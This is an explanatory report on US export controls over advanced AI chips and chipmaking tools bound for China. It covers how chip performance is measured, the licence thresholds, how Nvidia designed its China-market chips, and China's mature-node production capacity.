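# China's access to advanced AI chips under US export controls

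## What makes a chip advanced and how computing power is counted

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines used to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include the H100 from the American company Nvidia and the Ascend series from the Chinese electronics group Huawei. The rules affect a small part of a very large industry, and most chips do other work, such as charging batteries, driving screens and running washing machines.

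China produced 497.6 billion integrated circuits in the first ten months of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, according to industry ministry figures in Global Times' *China's electronics manufacturing revenue rises 21.4% as AI demand supports growth* (2026). Daily output averaged more than 1.5 billion in the first half of the year, as Mo and Li (2026) reported in *China's daily IC output tops 1.5 billion units*. AI chips are a tiny share of that total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is a newsletter's attempt to count all the AI computing power within China's reach. Its unit estimates add up to about 2.4 million accelerators from ten Chinese designers, led by Huawei.

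Counting units is a crude way to compare chip output, since a battery controller and an accelerator each count as one. The statistics bureau's spokesperson credited the growth in output to demand for AI-related chips, but an AI data centre also needs memory, power regulators and controllers, so outsiders can infer very little about accelerators from the growth rate. Volume is also a poor guide to value in Taiwan. TSMC, the world's largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips that others design), shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026. Its two newest families of chips made up a fairly small share of those wafers but 41% of its revenue, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

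### Nodes and their names

Engineers sort chips by node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area and usually less energy used per operation. For AI, this means more arithmetic per chip and per watt. The number is no longer a measurement. IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors* points out that most of the critical features of a 7-nanometre transistor are considerably larger than 7 nanometres, and the mismatch goes back decades.

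A recent teardown shows how misleading node names can be. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on its best node, N+3, which analysts class as a third-generation 7-nanometre process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut the chip open and measured its minimum metal pitch, the spacing at which the finest wires repeat, at 32.5 nanometres. That is slightly smaller than the 36 nanometres of current Intel processors on the 18A node, even though 18A stands for 1.8 nanometres.

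SMIC's N+3 node trails Intel's 18A in transistors per square millimetre, which is a better yardstick than any single dimension. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 million, 38% below the densest version of 18A and a little above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a late member of its 7-nanometre family. Intel's node can go down to a pitch of 32 nanometres, and it moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which relieves crowding at the front. Density does not measure speed or power consumption.

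The leading edge is the newest node in volume production anywhere in the world. TSMC says its 2-nanometre node reached volume production in the last quarter of 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it accounted for 8% of the company's sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. TSMC's next node may already have replaced it as the leading edge. International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* (2026) relayed an August report that this node would enter mass production in the fourth quarter.

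US rules define an advanced node for logic chips as the 16/14-nanometre generation or anything newer. That includes technology that is many years old, since TSMC delivered its first working 16-nanometre chip for a customer in 2014. SMIC's N+3 is an advanced node but is well behind the leading edge. It is closest to TSMC's 7-nanometre family, which entered production in 2018, and TSMC has since introduced 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre nodes. The teardown firm TechInsights also found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that N+3 is significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5-nanometre processes.

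The trailing edge covers nodes of 28 nanometres and above, which the industry also calls mature or legacy nodes. TSMC first offered a 28-nanometre process in 2011. A 28-nanometre line built in China today with new machines would still be trailing edge.

### One chip from design to server

Many companies help make a single accelerator such as Nvidia's B200, which first shipped in late 2024. Nvidia designs it in the United States but has no chip factory of its own. The main suppliers of design software, Synopsys and Cadence, are also American. TSMC in Taiwan etches the finished design into silicon wafers and cuts them into dies. Each B200 contains two large logic dies, the parts that calculate. TSMC also builds chips for Nvidia's American competitors AMD and Broadcom, and a market analyst in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) even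 claimed that every leading AI chip is made in its factories.

TSMC's most important tools are lithography machines, which project a circuit pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive film on the wafer. The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of the advanced ones. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lets them print much finer features in one step. ASML is not allowed to sell EUV machines to China.

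A foundry without EUV can still make fine features by multiple patterning, which builds up one layer in several steps. Ahmad and Wagner reconstructed how SMIC probably does it for the fins, the upright slivers of silicon at the heart of each N+3 transistor:

1. A DUV machine prints ridges at a spacing of 128 nanometres.
2. The foundry coats the ridges with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls.
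3. It removes the ridges. Each has left two thin walls behind, so there are now twice as many lines at half the spacing.
4. A second round of coating and etching doubles the lines again, and the spacing falls to 32 nanometres.

Multiple patterning works, but it adds masks and process steps. Each additional pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it, and a small error early on can ruin the die. N+3 needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC's N6 reaches a similar overall density with double patterning.

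Logic dies can hold only a little data. The rest is stored beside them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies with very wide connections to the processor. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both in South Korea. HBM is expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's database of chip sales, puts the cost at $10 to $20 per gigabyte and estimates that a whole B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, so memory would make up roughly 30% to 60% of its production cost.

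TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, connects the logic dies and memory stacks by placing them side by side on a shared base full of fine wiring. Demand for it remains strong, according to analysts in The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). American companies such as Dell and Supermicro then build the packaged chips into servers. Most B200s end up in racks of 72, where Nvidia's NVLink network lets each chip exchange data with the others at up to 1,800 gigabytes a second. Estimates of a rack's price range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million.

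Huawei's supply chain has the same stages but different firms. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, SMIC now makes most of them, and Huawei's Unified Bus network links 384 of them in the CloudMatrix 384 system. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that this network has less than half the bandwidth of NVLink.

### Operations, precision and the H100-equivalent

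AI chips are usually measured by their peak number of operations per second, where an operation is one multiplication or one addition. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits, or lower precision, are less exact, but they take up less memory and need less circuitry. Peak speed roughly doubles when the bit length halves, so an H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Comparing two chips at different precisions can therefore misstate their relative speed by a factor of two or four.

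Adding up different models of chip requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent: a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divided by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because the major laboratories now use it widely for both training and inference. (US rules use a cousin of this measure, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by bit length.)

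Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. The unit leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its computing circuits, so it can reverse a comparison between chips. The clearest example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s and converts them to about 224,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.15 each.

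Suppose a single chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. For each token it produces, meaning a word or part of a word, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so the reading takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07. A chip with the same memory but only 15% of the arithmetic speed would take 0.47 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Because the chip reads and calculates at the same time, each token would still take about 21 milliseconds, and a user would see no difference. Yet the second chip counts for 85% less in H100-equivalents. The H20 should do better than this imaginary chip, because Nvidia gave it unusually high memory bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably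 more powerful than an H100 for serving users.

The result is arguable because it depends on how many people the chip serves at once. The chip can read the parameters once to produce a token for every user in a batch, but each added user requires more arithmetic. In the example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 45 simultaneous users on the weaker chip and about 300 on the H100, so an operator with heavy traffic gets much more output from the H100. Long conversations reduce this advantage because the chip must also reread each user's stored context from memory for every token.

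Counting chips by arithmetic speed can overstate computing power because it ignores networking. The H800, an earlier Nvidia model for China, had roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slower links to other chips. ChinaTalk counts 116,423 H800s as 116,423 H100-equivalents, although a job spread over thousands of them can lose time while chips wait for one another's data.

Chips also fall short of their specifications by different amounts. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C has 76% of the H100's 16-bit speed and nearly the same memory bandwidth. In tests that Blablová and Rahman cite, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek measured its performance at about 60% of the H100's. Software probably accounts for some of the shortfall. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers often describe as unstable and badly documented.

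### Training, inference and experiments

Training adjusts a model's parameters using data. A common rule of thumb is that it takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens would then take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would finish in about two and a half weeks. Chips process thousands of tokens each time they read the parameters from memory, so training is normally limited by arithmetic rather than memory. For training, the H100-equivalent is therefore a reasonable unit, and an H20 does about a seventh as much work as an H100.

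The computing power of many chips can be added together only if the network between them is fast enough. Chips in a training run share their results at every step, so training needs a large cluster with fast links and few failures. Ten thousand chips split among fifty companies therefore cannot handle the same training run as ten thousand in one building. Blablová and Rahman cited this fragmentation as one reason Huawei's planned output for 2025 would not be enough to train frontier models, the most capable of the day.

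Inference means running the finished model for users. The work splits into separate requests, so smaller clusters in different cities can handle it, using hardware from more than one maker. For inference, memory often matters more than arithmetic speed. In mid-2025 many Chinese developers kept their scarce Nvidia chips for large training runs and used Ascends for inference. ByteDance and Tencent, two of the country's largest internet companies, had both described such plans. Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference. It is a form of training in which the model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores, and writing those answers is inference.

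Research experiments are trial runs in which a laboratory tests ideas before committing to a large training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats research as a separate use from training and inference. A typical experiment needs far fewer chips than a final training run and does not need a giant cluster, but a laboratory may want to run hundreds of experiments at once.

A company that complains of a chip shortage may be short of chips for inference, training or experiments, and the symptoms differ. Too little inference capacity leads to usage limits, slow answers or higher prices, all of which customers can see. A developer without a large, well-connected cluster has to train smaller models or take longer to train them, however many H20s it owns. A shortage of chips for experiments is much harder to detect from outside, because the effect is mostly that some ideas go untested.

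## How to tell whether a chip or a chipmaking tool is controlled

To find out whether a sale needs a US licence, an exporter checks four things in order: what the item is, where it is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and what the buyer will use it for. An advanced AI chip needs a licence if the destination, the parent company or the end use is Chinese. Most other goods need one only if the buyer is on a blacklist or plans a restricted use.

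### What the item is

The Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, gives each kind of item a code. AI chips come under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. Whether a processor belongs in 3A090 depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formulas:

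- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the operations per second they list. If the chip works at several precisions, the exporter must use whichever gives the highest TPP. The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors, the upright kind found at the 16/14-nanometre node and below.

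A data-centre chip is controlled if it fits any row of this table:

| Code | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside both codes if their TPP is below 4,800. Law firms summarising the latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, report no change to these numbers.

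The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The 8-bit figure gives the same result. The TPP alone is enough to make the chip controlled, so the exporter doesn't need to calculate its performance density, which is about 19 for a die of 814 square millimetres.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 76% of the H100's 16-bit speed, has a TPP of about 12,000, so it would also fall under 3A090.a.

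### How Nvidia designed around the thresholds

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which used a different test. It controlled chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processing performance the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

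A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. BIS also added performance density thresholds, because under a TPP limit alone, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that each stayed below 4,800. The thresholds catch such chips, but a slow chip with a large die can still pass.

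Nvidia's H20 falls just below the control thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, and its performance density is only about 2.9 because it uses the same large die as the H100. At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit would have been 1.6, and 3A090.b would have covered the H20. Below 2,400 the limit is 3.2, so 3A090.b does not cover it. Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 without affecting its classification.

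As part of the October 2023 package, BIS also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers that relied on foreign factories, along with their subsidiaries (13 entities in all), and told foundries that they would need a licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

### Where the item goes, who owns the buyer and what it is for

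Country Group D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The list has 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). For export control purposes, China includes Hong Kong, and the rules list Macau separately. An AI chip classified under 3A090.a or 3A090.b needs a licence to go to any of these places.

It also needs a license for many destinations outside D:5. Groups D:1 and D:4 include most of the Middle East. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but that companies with American parents can avoid the requirement if the seller reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates,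 with an exception for preapproved companies.

If the destination does not itself trigger a licence requirement, the exporter checks who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, a sale of AI chips has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer is located. BIS now says the test has always covered more than the company that receives the chips. In its reading, which Holland & Knight describes as expansive, a sale is also "for" a Chinese company if that company pays for the chips through someone else or rents most of the computing power remotely.

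The Entity List is a separate check on the buyer. It names companies and institutions that BIS regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy, and suppliers generally need a licence to sell them anything under US jurisdiction, including goods that other Chinese companies can buy without one. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.

Subsidiaries are a weak point in the restrictions on listed companies. In September 2025, BIS automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. It suspended this Affiliates Rule six weeks later as part of a trade agreement with China, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027. Until then, the restrictions generally apply only to the companies named, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November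 10* (2025). An unlisted subsidiary of Huawei may therefore be able to buy an ordinary American component that Huawei cannot. A seller still needs a licence to supply that subsidiary with an H100, because the separate headquarters test for AI chips remains in force.

The last thing to check is how the item will be used. A seller needs a licence for items that it knows will help a Chinese factory make advanced-node chips. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security has also required a licence for certain activities by "U.S. persons" that support such production, so an American engineer may need one even to service a foreign-made machine at such a factory. The November 2026 rule also restricted use in data centres outside the United States that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s.

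### Why US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan or Shanghai

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and the chip may never pass through the United States, but BIS still claims jurisdiction over it through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that an item made abroad can fall under US law, even with no American content, if it is the direct product of American technology, software or essential factory equipment. In practice, almost every advanced chip meets this test, because its designer uses American software and its foundry uses American machines.

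The rule has several versions for different goods and buyers. The version for AI chips covers anything that meets the 3A090 thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended it to every destination, and BIS kept that extension in November 2026. A foreign server maker cannot remove a chip from US jurisdiction by building it into its own product (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

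In May 2025 guidance, BIS said that any Chinese-designed chip above the 3A090 thresholds is probably subject to US rules, wherever it is made, and may have been made in violation of them. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), anyone who uses such chips without authorisation risks enforcement, including companies outside the United States. That risk is a deterrent for a bank or cloud provider in Europe or the Gulf, but it is hard to see how BIS could enforce the rules against a Chinese data centre that buys all its equipment at home.

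### Chipmaking tools and memory

The controls on tools combine a list of machines with a test of what the factory makes. In October 2022, BIS listed certain tools that needed a licence for export to China. It also restricted many unlisted goods if the seller knew they would go to a Chinese factory making logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. The same machine can therefore need a licence for an advanced factory but not for one making older types of chip. The factory test can be hard to apply because a seller may not know what a factory will produce in two years.

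The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the list, effective 17 November 2023. One change extended US jurisdiction to more immersion lithography machines, the DUV models that print through a thin layer of water. Some of ASML's older models had contained too little American content to be covered. The rule removed the minimum for American content for machines going to advanced factories, unless the exporting country had its own control on them.

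The Netherlands and Japan also control chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by withholding a licence. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's more capable immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i up. A year later it extended the requirement to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, taking over licensing that the American rule of 2023 had introduced, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment. Japan began to license 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Neither country copied the American restriction on what its citizens may do to help a Chinese factory.

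In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended US jurisdiction over foreign tools much further. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers a short list of sensitive machines going anywhere in China. The other covers nearly all remaining controlled tools, but only for factories marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS added 140 entities to the list at the same time and gave the Footnote 5 mark to 16 new or existing entries.

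Under both versions, a single American chip inside a chipmaking tool can be enough to give BIS jurisdiction, and BIS told exporters to presume that every tool contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules cover virtually every chipmaking tool in the world. Japan and the Netherlands avoided the harshest effects because BIS exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, but South Korea did not get the exemption.

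BIS also began controlling HBM in December 2024. Until then, a Chinese company that could obtain logic dies could legally buy the memory to go with them. The new code, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second through a package of about 120 square millimetres, so its density is nearly 7. The control applies to HBM sold by itself or with only a simple interface chip, but not to memory already packaged with a processor, so the HBM inside an H20 needs no licence of its own.

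### When a foundry does not know what it is making

A foundry that receives a die layout may not know what the finished product will do. In 2024, TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei Ascend accelerator, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. Under this rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip at the 16/14-nanometre node or below is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a unless shown otherwise.

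Under the original rule, it could overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. A designer with the right status could attest to the chip's TPP and performance density. "Approved" designers are on a BIS list. "Authorised" ones have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to let the foundry pass information about their business to BIS.
2. The foundry could package the chip itself outside China and Macau, and attest that it contained fewer than 30 billion transistors.
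3. A packaging company on another BIS list could do the packaging and give the same attestation.

The foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the dies' area by the node's transistor density. On TSMC's N6, at 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up about 279 square millimetres. That is more than enough area for a phone processor but only about a third of an H100's. For packages without HBM, the limit rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

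Under the transistor limit, Chinese designers could therefore still legally have smaller advanced-node chips made abroad. The November 2026 rule closed this route for designers located in China, the other D-group countries or the five newly controlled countries, or with a parent company there. They now generally need approved or authorised status. A Chinese designer cannot be authorised, so its only option is approval by BIS.

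BIS also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips whose designer has neither status. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli companies, because Israel is not among the countries whose designers can be authorised. TSMC has reportedly held back some shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checks their status. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) traces the report to a Nikkei Asia story, which TSMC has not confirmed. A source in that story said the rule also affects chips for phones and self-driving cars. If so, it will hurt Chinese companies outside the data-centre business.

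### The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend its AI chip controls beyond China and other high-risk countries with the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement. Eighteen allies could receive chips under an exception, arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial, and the rest of the world got national allocations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2025). Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips per customer per year were exempt. The rule also covered the weights, or trained parameters, of closed AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

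Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) noted that the older controls on China, and on Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, would continue. The AI Diffusion Rule was not formally repealed until the November 2026 rule, which removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and the exceptions for allies and small orders.

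In the eighteen months in between, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia could buy H100s without a license. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide requirement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was not enforcing. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that such a subsidiary still needed a license. The headquarters test dated from 2023, so the promise not to enforce the 2025 rule did not affect it.

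The guidance was stricter on sellers than the original test. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), the test applied in 2023 only if the seller knew about the Chinese parent, whereas BIS could now penalise a seller who did not know. BIS was more lenient with data centres, letting legitimate operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

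### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to check only the shipping address, because the need for a licence can also depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent is. A server shipped from Taiwan to Frankfurt needs a licence if the German buyer's ultimate parent is in Beijing, even though shipping to Germany would not otherwise require one. Selling an H100 to a Chinese buyer requires a licence even if the buyer is not on the Entity List.

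Calculating TPP from a chip's data sheet can double the result by mistake. Nvidia often advertises speeds with sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications by zero, and the H100 reaches 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second this way. TPP counts only speed without sparsity. Multiplying a data-sheet figure by the 2 in the TPP formula doubles the result again.

Companies can sometimes get a licence to sell controlled chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review, which opened a legal route to China for Nvidia's H200. The US government can also impose controls on a chip below the thresholds without changing either formula. In April 2025, it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

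## What China's older production lines can and cannot supply

US controls do not restrict most Chinese chip production, because most of it is at trailing-edge nodes of 28 nanometres and above. These older lines make cheap parts for cars, phones and household appliances. National chip output grew from 108.72 billion chips in 2015 to 484.28 billion in 2025 (Wang 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). The older lines cannot make a competitive AI chip, but they supply other parts that an AI data centre needs. They also give Chinese companies revenue and experience that help with more advanced chips.

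### China's share of world capacity

China probably has about a third of the world's trailing-edge capacity, or somewhat more, though estimates depend on what they include. The trade association SEMI China put the country's share of capacity at 22 to 40 nanometres at 37% in 2026, rising to 42% by 2028, according to The Indian Express' *AI boom accelerates China's chip industry growth* (2026). The share is lower in older factories that use 8-inch wafers. Chinese companies account for 1.7 million of the world's 7.7 million wafers a month there, or 22%, according to a SEMI forecast in 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席！日媒感叹：成熟芯片赛道被中企卷翻了* (2026).

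The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce forecast that China's share of capacity across all mature nodes would grow from 29% in 2023 to 33% in 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023). The share is still rising, and Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the current expansion in 12-inch wafer capacity, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026).

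鉅亨網's *中國豪奪全球70%成熟製程訂單 美禁令成最強助攻* relayed a much larger figure from the Japanese news agency Kyodo, which claimed that 70% of the world's mature-node orders now go to Chinese factories. The same article puts China's share of capacity at 39% in 2027. For Chinese factories to fill 70% of orders with that share, factories elsewhere would have to be running at about a quarter of their capacity, and they are much busier than that.

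SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, could process about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, according to Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). That equals roughly half a million 12-inch wafers a month, because SMIC counts each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 eight-inch ones, the ratio of their areas (*Announcement of 2026 Interim Results*, 2026). SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter, when its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*.

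Hua Hong, the second Chinese foundry group, makes microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips. Its third-quarter revenue was $987 million (Feng, 2026, *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*). Nexchip, a newer company, makes display drivers and image sensors, and ranked eighth in the world by revenue in early 2026. Consumer electronics brought in 40.6% of SMIC's third-quarter wafer revenue, and smartphones 14.3%. Chips from older lines are also used in industrial controllers, radio parts and defence systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*.

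### Why the totals say little about AI chips

SMIC's 1.12 million wafers include those from its advanced lines, and the total counts a wafer of display drivers the same as a wafer of Huawei accelerators. The company breaks down its sales by region, application and wafer size, but not by node. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, wrote in 聯合新聞網's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* that the vast majority of SMIC's output is at 28 nanometres and above. The seven research projects in SMIC's interim report also all concern 28-nanometre or older technology, but this is weak evidence about its priorities because a company on the Entity List has good reason not to advertise its advanced work.

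Export figures are even less informative. China exported $341.07 billion of integrated circuits in the first ten months of 2026, 111.1% more than a year earlier, which Global Times (2026) presented as a sign of rapid technological progress. This figure measures the value of the exports, so higher prices raise it even if the number of chips stays the same. If the number of exported chips had grown by 25%, for example, the average price would have risen by about 69%.

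Memory prices are the most likely explanation for the increase in China's chip exports. The Chinese memory maker CXMT expected its revenue for the first nine months to rise more than 700%, which it attributed to sharply higher prices as well as demand and utilisation, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026). The industry's statistics body expects world chip sales to grow 90% in 2026, largely because of memory. Much of China's increase therefore follows the market. Some of the exports also come from foreign companies, because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China.

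### Could a 28-nanometre line make an AI chip?

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. Nvidia's last large 28-nanometre graphics chip, the GM200 of 2015, had 8 billion on 601 square millimetres, or about 13 million per square millimetre. At that density, the H100's transistors would cover about 6,010 square millimetres. A standard lithography machine can print a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, so the design would need at least seven maximum-size dies. At an optimistic density of 20 million transistors per square millimetre, it would still need five.

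China has enough wafers to build chips from sets of seven older dies. About 60 dies of the maximum size fit on a 12-inch wafer, enough for eight sets. If SMIC devoted a tenth of its capacity to the project, it could print about 400,000 sets a month, before losses to defects. The difficulties are the energy the chips would use and the cost of making so many dies work as one.

Smaller transistors generally use less energy per operation because they move less electric charge at a lower voltage. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28-nanometre chip that went into service in 2015 for inference only, could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second within a power limit of 75 watts. Matching the H100's peak 8-bit speed would take about 22 of these chips and 1,600 watts, compared with 700 watts for the H100, though an operator with cheap electricity might accept the higher power use.

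This comparison overstates the old chip's capability, though. The first TPU calculated only with whole numbers and read its memory at 34 gigabytes per second, about 1% of the H100's rate. Even 22 of them together would have less than a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth, so they would generate text slowly with a large language model. Faster memory would help, but it would use more power, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China.

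Training is harder still, because it usually needs floating-point arithmetic, which takes larger circuits. Google's second TPU, the first that could train models, used a 16-nanometre process, which US rules would class as advanced. It needed 280 watts for 46 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, matching an H100 would take about 6,000 watts, more than eight times what the H100 uses. Part of that difference comes from improvements in chip design since 2017 rather than from the process, and a Chinese company could apply those improvements to chips made on an older process.

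Sending data between joined dies takes more time and energy than moving it within one die, and running a large model would require constant transfers between dies. Each added die also raises the chance of an assembly error. If each die has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, 93% of packages with seven dies will work, but only 80% of packages with 22. One bad connection can waste all the good dies in the package, along with any expensive memory.

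A 28-nanometre accelerator could be useful for small models or specialised inference. But training a frontier model on such chips would require several times as much electricity as training it on H100s, and many more connections between chips.

### What old lines contribute to advanced computing

Every AI server needs power and control chips, and older lines make most of them. Power-management chips turn the server's electricity supply into the low, steady voltages that processors need. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said demand for AI-related power chips, specialty memory and controllers had grown faster than expected in the third quarter, according to Global Times.

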